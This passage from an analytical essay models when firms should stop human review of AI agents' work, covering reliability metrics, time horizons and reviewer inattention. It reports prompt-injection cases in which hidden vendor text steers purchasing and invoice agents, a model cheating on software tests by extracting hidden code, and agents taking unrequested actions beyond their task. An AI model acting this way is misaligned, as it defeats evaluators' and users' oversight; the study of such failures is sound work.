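The employer has its own payoff, which Huang and colleagues call worker quality. The employer usually gains more from success and loses more from failure than the worker does, and it bears only part of the burden of her effort. She may therefore delegate when her employer would rather she did not.

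This worked example uses their default settings. A worker gets the task right 75 per cent of the time, at an effort cost of 1 unit. The difference between success and failure is worth 14 units to her and 26 to her employer, who counts her effort at 30 per cent of its cost to her. We also assume that she cannot spot any of the AI's errors and that running the AI is free.

If the AI is right 65 per cent of the time, the worker saves 1 unit of effort by delegating but loses 0.10 × 14, or 1.4 units, from extra failures. She therefore does the work by hand, and her employer's payoff is 7.2. With a better AI that is right 70 per cent of the time, she loses only 0.7 units from extra failures, so she delegates everything. Her employer saves 0.3 units on her effort but loses 0.05 × 26, or 1.3 units, from extra failures, and its payoff falls to 6.2. The better AI makes the employer worse off, even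 though the worker chooses rationally and knows exactly how accurate the AI is.

In this example the harm is temporary. The worker starts delegating when the AI's accuracy reaches about 68 per cent, and her employer's payoff is back to its old level at about 74 per cent. The model also gives no reason to avoid unchecked delegation to an AI that is more accurate than the worker, since that raises the success rate and saves effort. It is therefore a weaker argument than it first appears against delegating to very reliable systems, which are central to the case for delegation.

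A similar drop occurs under the break-even rule, however, and it affects even very reliable systems. When 0.76 per cent of the agent's payments are wrong and the clerk catches four in five of them, about 0.15 per cent go out wrong. If the agent improves slightly, to 0.74 per cent, and the company stops reviewing payments, all of the agent's errors go out, nearly five times as many as before. The company loses nothing, because the money it saves on review covers the cost of the extra errors. But a supplier who must chase a missing payment is worse off until the agent's own error rate falls below 0.15 per cent.

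Huang and colleagues also consider how rewards, time pressure and training affect checking. If an employer can observe checking and rewards it directly, more workers check what they delegate. When time is short, some workers who would have done the task by hand delegate it unchecked, because they no longer have time to do it themselves and they check too poorly for checking to be worthwhile. Training in checking can backfire if it makes a worker confident enough to delegate but not good enough to catch many errors.

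All of this is theory, and the paper applies it to data only as an illustration. The data come from an experiment where 33 clinicians read X-rays with and without an AI's predictions. The illustration uses one clinician and 38 cases, and counts a reading as correct only if it matched the experts' labels on all 14 conditions. The clinician alone was right in 44.7 per cent of cases, the AI alone in 36.8 per cent, and the clinician with the AI in 39.5 per cent. By the paper's estimate from these figures, the clinician caught about 9 per cent of the AI's errors and would do better to work without it.

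The exercise cannot show that clinicians behave as the model assumes. To work out how much the clinician cared about being right, Huang and colleagues assumed that the clinician had already chosen the best level of checking. They also excluded the 4.9 per cent of cases in which the clinician overrode a correct AI reading, because the baseline model does not allow for such mistakes. Any full account of the cost of review should include these wrong rejections.

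### Errors that spread

Both models so far treat each error as a separate event, but an agent's errors can be linked. If the invoice agent saves a wrong account number in a supplier's record, every later payment to that supplier goes to the wrong account until somebody notices. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, 2026) gives the example of a purchasing agent that reads a vendor's web page containing a hidden instruction to treat a rival's quotes as unavailable. The agent makes 40 purchases at 20 per cent above the market price before the monthly review.

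Their model asks what share of actions, *a*, an organisation should leave unreviewed. As before, *c* is the cost of reviewing one action. Let *h* be the expected harm from one unreviewed action on its own, and let β measure how strongly errors propagate when other actions also go unreviewed. The average cost per action is:

*T*(*a*) = *c*(1 − *a*) + *ha*(1 + β*a*)

The first part is the cost of reviewing the remaining actions. The second is the harm from the unreviewed ones, which grows faster than their number because one unchecked error can feed into the next unchecked action. Raising *a* slightly saves *c* in review and adds *h*(1 + 2β*a*) in harm. The cost is lowest where the two are equal, which gives:

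*a*\* = (*c* − *h*)/(2β*h*)

This is a valid share only if it lies between 0 and 1. It is above 0 only if *h* is less than *c*. If *h* is equal to or greater than *c*, each unreviewed action does at least as much harm as a review would cost, so the organisation should review everything. The share is below 1 only if *c* is less than *h*(1 + 2β). If review costs more than that, the organisation should review nothing, even though errors spread. When β is zero, no value of *c* meets both conditions, and the model reduces to the all-or-none rule.

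For the invoice company, *h* is the harm that a review would have prevented, or *qdL*. With the clerk's catch rate of 0.8 and a loss of $500, that is $400 times the error rate. Take β as 1.5, the value that Darapaneni and colleagues use in their illustrations, which makes each unreviewed action two and a half times as harmful when nobody reviews anything. The best share of payments to leave unreviewed is then:

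| Error rate | Harm per unreviewed payment (*h*) | Best share unreviewed (*a*\*) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75% | $3.00 | 0 |
| 0.6% | $2.40 | 8% |
| 0.3% | $1.20 | 50% |
| 0.19% or lower | $0.75 or lower | 100% |

Under the simple rule, review would end all at once when the error rate fell to 0.75 per cent. With propagation, it declines gradually and ends when the error rate reaches a quarter of that level. Propagation therefore delays full delegation but does not prevent it. If the agent errs once in 2,000 payments, any review is worthwhile only if β exceeds 7, which means that an unreviewed payment is more than eight times as harmful when nothing is reviewed as when nearly everything is.

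The result also depends on the company's other controls. A circuit breaker, for example, limits how far an error can spread, which lowers β and reduces the cost of dropping review. Stronger safeguards can therefore lead a company to delegate decisions sooner. That is reasonable if the safeguards work, but a company that overestimates them will stop reviewing too early.

Darapaneni and colleagues present the model as conceptual and acknowledge that no one has estimated its parameters. The shape of its curve is also an assumption. Harm might instead stay flat until errors reach a critical system and then rise sharply, in which case a moderate share of unreviewed actions would look safe until that point. The model gives a good reason why partial review can be best, but a company cannot use it to decide how much review to keep.

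### Whether delegation should rise sharply

The all-or-none rule and the worker model both produce sudden switches, but only for one task or one worker with fixed costs and risks, so they don't imply that delegation will arrive suddenly across the economy.

The invoice company already has many thresholds, because its invoices differ in size. Solving the rule for the loss gives the smallest loss that justifies a review, *c*/(*dq*). When the agent errs once in 2,000 payments, the clerk should review only those where a mistake would cost more than $7,500. When it errs once in 20,000, the figure rises to $75,000. Each payment stops being reviewed at a single error rate, but the payments where mistakes cost least reach that point first, so the clerk's workload shrinks gradually as the agent improves.

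The same holds for a whole economy. Suppose 1,000 kinds of task have break-even error rates ranging from one in ten to one in a million, with 200 tasks in each tenfold band. If AI is equally reliable at all of them, each tenfold fall in its error rate across that range makes review no longer worth its cost for another 200 tasks, so delegation rises gradually as AI becomes more reliable.

The number of tasks not worth reviewing would jump if many tasks had similar break-even error rates. Suppose that for 600 of the tasks, a review costs $3 and catches 80 per cent of errors, and each missed error loses between $300 and $800. Review breaks even on these tasks at error rates between 0.47 and 1.25 per cent, so if the error rate fell from 1.5 to 0.4 per cent, review would stop being worth its cost for all 600. Routine office work may well have such clusters, since many clerks earn similar wages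 and handle similar sums.

The way companies buy and manage AI could also lead them to drop human review in jumps rather than gradually. One new model can cut error rates at thousands of firms in the same week. A company may set one approval policy for a whole department instead of a threshold for each task, and a software vendor may change a default that its customers never revisit. In each case, companies would remove many review steps at once despite their different thresholds, including some still worth keeping.

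Other features of the models make the switch more gradual. When Huang and colleagues add a private cost that grows with the square of the share delegated, such as the trouble of reorganising one's work around the AI, some workers delegate only part of their tasks. Letting tasks vary in difficulty also smooths the boundary between better and worse results for the employer. In practice, a manager who is unsure of the agent's error rate may keep review for some time after it has stopped being worthwhile.

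The software company that He and colleagues studied looks more like the gradual case, since people there still reviewed most code changes after output surged. That would fit if the less risky changes had crossed their thresholds first, but it would also fit if the team had run out of time and skipped reviews without regard to risk.

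## How reliability is measured and how much evidence a threshold needs

Under the break-even rule, the finance director should stop reviewing payments once the agent gets fewer than 0.75 per cent of them wrong. She can follow the rule only if she knows the agent's error rate on her own invoices and has reason to think it will stay there. Premise 2 assumes both conditions hold.

### Agents with the same average

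Suppose two agents each get 99 per cent of invoices right. One fails on every invoice in a foreign currency and on nothing else. The other fails at random, so it might pay an invoice correctly on Monday and get an identical one wrong on Tuesday. The company can avoid the first agent's errors by sending foreign-currency invoices to the clerk. With the second, it has to review every invoice or accept the errors.

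*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) proposes twelve measures of such differences, grouped under four properties that engineers demand of aircraft and nuclear plants. An agent is consistent if it behaves the same way when it repeats a task, robust if it copes with reworded instructions or a failing tool, and predictable if its stated confidence matches its results. It is safe, in the paper's narrow sense, if it rarely breaks rules and does little harm when it breaks them.

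One measure of consistency of outcomes is the average of (2*p* − 1)² over all tasks, where *p* is the share of successes when an agent runs the same task several times. An agent that always solves the same 60 per cent of tasks and always fails the rest scores 1, while an agent with a 60 per cent chance on every task scores 0.04, although their average success is the same.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that require browsing the web and working with files. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, and they kept only the 26 of its 50 tasks that an earlier check had found free of errors. They ran each agent on each task five times, then tested it with five rewordings of the instructions, changed data formats, and tools that failed a fifth of the time.

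Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose steadily, but overall reliability improved only moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task often failed it on another attempt. Most handled broken tools well, but some had trouble when the same request was reworded. Newer models were better at estimating their overall success rate. On τ-bench, however, most models' confidence was no better than chance at separating their successes from their failures, which makes it harder for a company to have its agent refer doubtful cases to a person. The most common rule violation on τ-bench was a wrong charge or refund.

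Error rates may still be falling despite this flat trend. Rabanser and colleagues designed their score to be independent of accuracy, whereas the break-even rule depends on the error rate. An agent also scores higher for taking the same actions in the same order, which matters more to an auditor than to a supplier. Inconsistency also disappears as errors do, so an agent that errs once in 2,000 payments must score at least 0.998 for consistency of outcomes. Rabanser and colleagues accept that a perfect agent would be perfectly consistent, but note that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks. Their results are therefore a good reason to keep reviewing today's general-purpose agents, but a weaker reason to expect that review will always be needed.

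### Errors over many steps

Most agent tasks have several steps. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, and any failure ruins the task, a task of *n* steps succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ. At 99 per cent per step, an agent completes 4 steps 96 per cent of the time but 100 steps about 37 per cent of the time. To complete 100 steps 99 per cent of the time, it needs a success rate of 99.99 per cent per step.

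The formula underestimates how often the whole task succeeds when errors share a cause. Suppose 1 per cent of invoices are illegible, and the agent gets every step wrong on those and every step right on the rest. Each step then succeeds 99 per cent of the time, and so does the whole task, however many steps it has.

Agents can also repair their own mistakes. If an agent fixes nine in ten of its errors before they matter, its effective error rate falls from 1 to 0.1 per cent per step, and it completes 100 steps about 90 per cent of the time. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), researchers at METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, reviewed roughly sixty transcripts of agents. They found that newer models were much better at adapting to mistakes instead of repeating them, but still struggled without clear feedback. A programming agent can run a test, see it fail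 and try again. The invoice agent gets no such signal when it pays the wrong supplier, and it can't take the money back.

### Time horizons

METR measures how an agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer. It times skilled people on a set of software tasks, runs the agent on the same tasks, and fits a curve of the agent's success rate against the human time. The agent's 50 per cent time horizon is the human time at which the fitted success rate is 50 per cent. The 80 per cent horizon comes from the same curve and is much shorter.

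Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation in which each minute of human work is a step with the same chance of failure. Doubling the length of a task then squares the probability of success. Under this model, an agent has a half-life, and its 80 per cent horizon should be ln 0.8/ln 0.5, or 0.322, times its 50 per cent horizon.

The prediction was close for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model Ord looked at, but it has been less accurate since. The table uses METR's estimates, including those for GPT-5 that were posted on a forum in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). Published values for Claude Mythos Preview at 80 per cent reliability range from 3 hours 6 minutes to 4 hours, the figure Naam gives in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*.

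| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ord's prediction for 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 15 min | 19 min |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 44 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (older task suite) | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 93 min |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 h | 3 to 4 h | at least 5 h 9 min |

Ord has since dropped the idea. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, quotes his new view that failure rates "systematically decline as the task goes on", but argues that METR's curve cannot support this either, because METR never observes the same task at several lengths. Suppose every task has a constant failure rate, but some tasks are far harder per minute than others. Agents fail the hard tasks even when they are short, which lowers the 80 per cent horizon, and complete the easy ones even when they are long, which keeps the 50 per cent horizon high. The combined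 curve then makes it look as if agents fail less as a task goes on, even though the failure rate within each task is constant.

Repeated runs help to show whether an agent's failures come from the task or from luck. Zhao cites a finding that in 83 per cent of METR's sets of runs, the agent either always succeeded or always failed, compared with about 60 per cent if the runs had been independent. Much of the failure therefore seems to come from the task. This is encouraging for a company, because it can learn which kinds of task not to give the agent. The finding is in some tension with the inconsistency that Rabanser and colleagues found, perhaps because METR's tasks take anywhere from seconds to many hours, so more of them are far too easy or far too hard for a given agent.

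None of this reaches the reliability that the invoice company needs. METR reported in its original paper that it had too little data to measure horizons confidently even at 95 per cent, and in 2026 Marcus complained in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that there were still no figures at 95 or 99 per cent. Extending the curves to 99 per cent reveals little, because the estimates depend heavily on the model used. For Claude Opus 4.5, METR's curve puts the 99 per cent horizon at about 7 seconds, while Ord's model, starting from the same 50 per cent horizon, puts it at about 4 minutes.

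Even the 50 per cent figures have become uncertain, because the best agents now solve most of the tasks. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model cheated more often than any earlier public model in the same test set-up, for example by extracting hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that the model's time horizon ranged from 11.3 to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted the cheating attempts. METR has since added longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that, in METR's November 2026 update, models such as GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about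 a working week.

### From benchmarks to a company's own work

METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs. Witkin points out in *Against the METR graph* that software scores all of them, none involves other agents, and very few carry a penalty for mistakes.

AI companies' internal records suggest that agents are less reliable than benchmarks indicate. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, a November 2026 update, estimates that the company's agents succeeded on 23 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours in March and 46 per cent in October. Success rates by type of work ranged from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models to users. Naam calculates that agents reach 80 per cent success only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, even after he raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous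 tasks and faulty tools. He calculates that benchmark-based estimates are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. Part of the gap comes from how task lengths are measured, since an expert in the field may be up to ten times faster than the people METR timed.

Internal records can also misstate how much AI agents have improved. The Russian report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) relays OpenAI's warning that employees may have changed which tasks they delegate as the models improved. The success rate would understate the improvement if employees handed over harder tasks, and overstate it if they learned to avoid tasks the agents do badly.

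The invoice company therefore can't look up its agent's error rate. It has to count errors on its own invoices.

### The rule of three

Suppose the clerk has carefully checked *n* payments and found none wrong. If the true error rate were *q*, the chance of finding no errors would be (1 − *q*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5 per cent and solving for *q* gives the highest error rate that is still plausible at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. This is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

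An agent that passed all 26 τ-bench tasks could still have an error rate of about 11 per cent, and one that passed all 165 GAIA tasks could still have an error rate of 1.8 per cent. Repeating the same tasks adds little evidence, because it doesn't show how the agent handles different ones.

The company does much better with its own payments. To show that the error rate is below 0.75 per cent, it needs about 400 cases without an error, which take less than a week if it pays 500 invoices a week. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 such cases, or 60 weeks.

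It is hard to prove that an agent meets the threshold when it is only slightly better than required. An agent that gets 0.5 per cent of payments wrong has a 13 per cent chance of handling 400 in a row without an error. A single error raises the number of payments needed from 400 to about 630.

A finance director who only wants the lowest average cost does not need 95 per cent confidence. If she initially treats every error rate as equally likely, her best estimate of the error rate after *n* clean cases is 1/(*n* + 2), about a third of the 95 per cent bound. About 130 clean payments would then be enough. Either way, premise 2 holds up well for frequent, routine payments, because the company can find out quickly and cheaply whether the agent has crossed the threshold.

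### Rare, hostile and changing cases

Changes to the bank details of large suppliers have a break-even error rate of about 4 in a million, so the company would need about 800,000 error-free changes to show that the agent's error rate is that low. At 20 such changes a year, that would take 40,000 years. Under the looser standard, it would take about 13,000 years.

The agent's record on ordinary payments can't supply the missing evidence about changes to bank details unless errors on both tasks have the same causes. Matching an invoice to a delivery record requires careful reading, while checking a request to change bank details requires questioning whether the sender is genuine. This difference weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's safeguard of requiring systems to perform reliably on less critical decisions first. A good record on small decisions can rule out a careless agent, but it cannot establish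 an error rate of a few in a million on a different task.

The rule of three also assumes that future cases resemble the ones already counted. A fraudster will look for a kind of invoice that fools the agent and, after finding one, can send it repeatedly. Thirty thousand honest invoices provide little evidence about how the agent handles that kind. Rabanser and colleagues left deliberate attacks out of their tests, so their robustness scores do not cover this case either.

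After a model update, the company may have to start counting again. If the vendor replaces the model every nine weeks, the company sees about 4,500 payments per version. Even if all of them are correct, the company cannot show that the current version's error rate is below about 1 in 1,500. It can shorten the wait by running each new version on old invoices, perhaps 30,000 in a night. This is a good solution for routine work, but old invoices do not contain layouts or frauds that appear later.

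People may delegate decisions even when they lack evidence. A manager who has seen two hundred good results may drop the review based on her impression, and for rare decisions she will probably never have more than an impression.

### Review as a source of evidence

The company can rerun old invoices only if it knows the right answer to each, usually because a clerk once checked it. Each review guards against an error and adds evidence of how often the agent errs. When the company drops the review after 400 clean payments, it stops collecting that evidence and may never find out that the agent errs only once in 2,000 payments, or that an update has raised the rate to one in 50.

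The company would still discover some errors. A supplier who receives too little will probably complain, but one who receives too much may not, so complaints give a biased estimate of the error rate. By continuing to check a random sample, the company can keep much of the information about errors that it would otherwise lose.

Evidence from review depends on how many of the agent's errors the reviewer catches. If the agent errs once in 2,000 payments and the clerk catches four errors in five, she stops one wrong payment in every 2,500. If her attention slips and she catches only one in five, she stops one in every 10,000. In the company's records, the agent would appear to have become four times as reliable, even though its error rate had not changed.

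## Why reviewers miss more as the system errs less

The break-even rule has so far relied on a fixed catch rate, with the clerk stopping four wrong payments in five whether the agent makes 25 mistakes a week or one a month. According to premise 3, people catch a smaller share of errors as errors become rarer, so she can't maintain that rate as the agent improves.

Psychologists and economists have several explanations for why reviewers miss errors. These are easy to confuse because they account for the same mistake, such as a clerk approving a payment she should have stopped. But the causes differ, so a remedy for one may not help with another.

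| Name | Cause | Remedy it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Vigilance decrement | A long time on watch | Breaks and shorter shifts |
| Low-prevalence effect | Few real errors among many cases | Planted test cases |
| Automation complacency | A steady machine, and other work to do | Fewer competing tasks |
| Approval fatigue | Many harmless requests | Fewer, more informative requests |
| Rational inattention | Careful reading that costs more than it gains | Rewards for catching errors, or easier checking |

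The low-prevalence effect and rational inattention are the most directly relevant to premise 3, because both grow stronger as errors become rarer. The clerk could experience a vigilance decrement or approval fatigue even if the agent's error rate never changed.

### Long watches

In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth wanted to know how long an airborne radar operator could work before performance suffered. In the test he published in 1948, people watched a pointer move around a plain surface in equal steps, one each second, and had to report when it skipped a step. Shalev, in *Mackworth’s clock is still ticking*, gives the rate as 12 skips in 20 minutes, or 1 per cent of the pointer's movements. People missed many more skips after the first half hour, and their performance stayed low for the rest of the session. Those who took a half-hour break after 30 minutes recovered fully.

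In one version of the experiment, the telephone rang after an hour with a message encouraging the watcher to try harder, and detection rose sharply. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, count the call as an interruption. They report that simply urging people to be attentive had no effect, but telling them how well they were doing helped. A finance director who reminds her clerk to read carefully may therefore achieve less than one who gives the clerk a break.

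Researchers still disagree about what declines during a watch. A watcher may get worse at telling a skip from a normal step, or may demand stronger evidence before reporting a skip. In 1995 See and colleagues combined 42 studies and found an average loss of 0.71 standardised units in the ability to tell signals from non-signals, a substantial effect. Thomson and colleagues later argued that such losses may be an illusion, because watchers raise so few false alarms that the number can hardly fall further. Growing reluctance to report anything can then look like failing perception. Klein and Feltmate accept that this can happen but think dismissing the loss altogether goes too far. The distinction affects the cost of review, because a clerk who grows more reluctant misses more bad payments but also stops fewer good ones, whereas a clerk whose perception has worsened misses more bad payments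 without that benefit.

The rarity of signals may also contribute to the decline. Klein and Feltmate describe an analysis of 30 studies in which watchers seemed to expect too many signals at first, then report fewer as they learned how rare the signals were. They also describe an experiment in which Baddeley and Colquhoun asked people to spot a slightly larger disk in a row of six. The share of rows with a larger disk ranged from 2 to 36 per cent, and when it was higher, people detected a greater proportion of the larger disks but also raised more false alarms.

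Most signals in vigilance experiments last only a moment, while an invoice stays on the screen until the clerk decides. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* draws the same distinction between vigilance experiments and reading medical scans. The vigilance research therefore applies better to someone watching an agent's actions scroll past than to someone approving payments one at a time.

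### Rare targets

In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner used a simulated baggage check to test how the rarity of targets affects detection. People missed 7 per cent of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only 1 per cent of the images did, according to the summary in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

Experts also miss more when targets are rare. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of a hospital's screening service, spread over nine months so that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a session where cancer was common. Radiologists missed a much larger share of the same cancers in daily work than in that session. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*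 cites this study and puts radiologists' miss rate as high as 30 per cent. The session differed from a working day in other ways too, so rarity may not account for the whole gap.

Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, list three ways in which rarity could cause misses. People may stop searching sooner, want more evidence before calling something a target, or look less at the features that identify it. The clerk might stop reading after the supplier's name and the total, notice an odd account number but assume it is fine, or never look at the account number.

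These results support premise 3, but the effect they show would barely change the company's decision. If the clerk's catch rate fell from 93 to 70 per cent, as in the 2005 experiment, the error rate at which her review breaks even would rise only from 0.65 to 0.86 per cent. However, the agent's errors may become far rarer than one in 100, and she could then miss an even larger share of them.

### A machine that is usually right

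An agent's past accuracy gives the clerk who reviews its work another reason to relax. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh studied this kind of complacency in 1993. Their participants did several flight-simulator tasks by hand while an automated system monitored the instruments for faults. The participants also had to notice when the system failed, and they noticed fewer failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it alternated between high and low. They did much better when watching the system was their only task.

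The experiment compared steady reliability with changing reliability, so it supports premise 3 only indirectly. It resembles the clerk's situation after two years with the same agent, when she has other work to do and has come to expect correct payments. The company could not sensibly make the agent's reliability vary to keep her alert, but it could take away some of her other work.

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge argued that this kind of job is badly designed. Engineers automate a process because they think people are unreliable, then ask a person to watch the automation and take over when it fails. People are poor at watching for rare failures. Taking over requires skills that fade without practice, and the failures are likely to be the hard cases. If the company installed the machine because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator may also have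 no good way to tell when one of its decisions is wrong.

A clerk may also skim because careful reading is not worth the effort, which economists call rational inattention. Suppose a ten-second glance catches 20 per cent of wrong payments, while a careful two-minute check catches 80 per cent. The extra time costs the company 92 cents per payment. When one payment in 20 is wrong, the careful check prevents an additional $15 of losses on average. When one in 2,000 is wrong, it prevents only an additional 15 cents, so the company should prefer the glance. The careful check is worth its cost only when more than about 0.31 per cent of payments are wrong. A clerk who bears only part of the loss would start skimming at a higher error rate than that, as in the model by Huang and colleagues.

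Better incentives may reduce inattention without curing it. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, unequal rewards for different targets improved the detection of rare ones. But when reward and frequency favoured different targets, frequency had the stronger effect on what people found.

### Approving an agent's commands

Most of the direct evidence about how people check AI agents comes from approval requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which users of its coding agent stop paying close attention after clicking "approve" many times. It reports that users accepted 93 per cent of requests, and Anthropic later put the figure at 97 per cent. A high approval rate does not by itself show that users are inattentive, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97 per cent of requests if 97 per cent were harmless.

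Measuring a reviewer's attention requires planting a request they should refuse. In a 2026 study, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor to work on coding tasks in a purpose-built workspace. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one approval request changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. None of the dangerous commands ran.

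Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused the command. Auto mode, in which a model does the reviewing, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. Testers refused about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests, while auto mode's rate stayed flat.

The testers caught only six commands that the automated reviewer missed, while the reviewer blocked 800 that the testers approved. Requiring both to approve a command would have raised the number stopped from 937 (89.0 per cent) to 943 (89.6 per cent).

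Anthropic sells the automated reviewer and ran the comparison itself, using commands that such a reviewer should be good at recognising. Still, the 89 per cent figure is not far from its other results. In Anthropic's earlier test on 52 real cases where the agent had overstepped its instructions, the automated reviewer missed 17 per cent.

The result for people is harder to apply elsewhere. The testers had none of their own files at risk, so clicking through may have been a reasonable way to finish the task. A developer protecting a live database would probably take more care. It is also unclear how much the testers knew about code, which matters because someone who doesn't recognise a dangerous command will approve it however closely she reads. The article calls them "paid professional testers", while a chart described by the programmer Simon Willison calls them "paid developers".

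Each tester saw only one planted command, so the fall from 17 to 5 per cent compares different people. Those who had already answered 50 requests may have clicked through them faster from the start, and Anthropic does not explain how the vendor chose when to show the planted command. The study also did not vary how rare dangerous commands were. It is good evidence that people can catch very few bad requests, and it suggests that they catch fewer as they answer more requests, but it does not directly test premise 3.

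Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3 per cent contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. This comparison avoids the artificial workspace, but users chose their own mode and may have used the two for different work. An AI model graded the harm.

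### Independent experiments

People also miss dangerous requests when such requests are common. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an auditor only the totals. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file and ask to send it to the auditor. The recipient is allowed and the file name looks ordinary, so a reviewer can't see the problem in the request itself.

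With a conventional prompt, volunteers approved 55 per cent of unsafe requests. Adding the exact details of the action reduced this to 43 per cent, and also adding the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps reduced it to 33 per cent. The best display presented the same facts as the log but stated the consequence directly, for example that the attachment came from raw invoice rows, and its users approved 24 per cent. With only 20 people per display, the final improvement could be due to chance, but the overall drop from 55 to 24 per cent is large. Many of the misses therefore came from a lack of information rather than a lack of attention.

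*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found 31 in which the approval request showed a command but not its effect on the files. For instance, a request to run a setup script looks routine even if the script contains harmful code, so even a rested and well-paid reviewer would approve it.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people who do not work in software supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the task, such as reading the user's bank transactions or buying a $25 lounge pass. Participants whose approval was required for every action let through 40 per cent of these seven. Some may have wanted what the agent offered, such as an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, which 88 per cent approved.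 Without that call, the share let through falls to 32 per cent.

Another group in Yan's study answered only ten requests, because an automated reviewer had already allowed eight harmless actions. Seven of the ten went beyond the task, and the group approved 46 per cent of these, even though fewer interruptions and a higher share of bad requests should both have helped it do better. The study took about 11 minutes, which may be too short for fatigue to build up. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that fewer requests will make people more careful.

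Players of an online game did better than Anthropic's testers, missing about a third of threats across 40,000 plays, according to scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*. But the purpose of the game was to spot threats, and its maker admits that some of the requests were ambiguous.

| People tested | Bad requests shown | Share of bad requests stopped |
|---|---|---|
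| Anthropic's paid testers | One per session | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt | 6 of 12 | 45% |
| Hossain and colleagues, consequence stated | 6 of 12 | 76% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 7 of 18 | 60% |

The lowest catch rate comes from the study with the rarest bad requests, as premise 3 predicts. But the studies also differ in their participants, tasks and definitions of a bad request, and none varied only how often errors occurred. Hossain and colleagues recommend that future studies do so. Until then, the case for applying premise 3 to the supervision of agents rests mainly on experiments with baggage images, mammograms and clock hands.

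### Dropping review or repairing it

If the clerk's catch rate fell from 80 to 13.6 per cent, her break-even error rate would rise from 0.75 per cent to 3/(0.136 × 500), or about 4.4 per cent. At the 5 per cent catch rate of testers who had already answered 50 requests, it would be 12 per cent, so review would cost more than it saved even if the agent got nearly one payment in eight wrong.

This calculation assumes that an inattentive clerk still takes two minutes and delays the payment. If she clicks after ten seconds and no queue forms, the review costs only about 8 cents, and the break-even rate is about 0.12 per cent even with a catch rate of 13.6 per cent. A poor check can therefore be worth having if it is nearly free. It becomes dangerous if the finance director mistakes it for a good one and so lets the agent handle larger sums.

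People draw opposite conclusions from low catch rates. Anthropic cited its study when it made auto mode the default for many customers, so that users no longer approve each action. Hossain and colleagues want to keep the approval step but give reviewers better evidence. The break-even rule can support either response, depending on the error rate and the loss.

If the agent gets 2 per cent of ordinary payments wrong, a clerk who catches 80 per cent of the errors prevents an average loss of $8 per payment, well above the $3 cost of review. If she catches only 13.6 per cent, she prevents an average loss of $1.36, so the company should either improve her checking or stop paying for it. If the agent gets only one in 2,000 payments wrong, even a perfect reviewer would prevent an average loss of just 25 cents, so no improvement in checking would make review worth its cost.

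Changes to large suppliers' bank details are worth reviewing even if the clerk is inattentive, because a mistake could cost $1 million. If the agent gets one change in 2,000 wrong, her review still prevents an average loss of $68, and an attentive review would prevent $400. The company could therefore justify spending up to $332 more per review to restore her attention. Anthropic also advises users to review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves, but this only helps if they read more carefully than the testers did.

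### Fewer, larger and clearer decisions

Some evidence suggests that reviewers' attention depends on what they are asked to approve and how often. Anthropic reports that users reject 39 per cent of the plans its coding agent proposes, but only 3 per cent of individual permission requests, so they don't approve everything by reflex. Plans come up less often than permission requests and describe the work in terms that users can compare with what they wanted.

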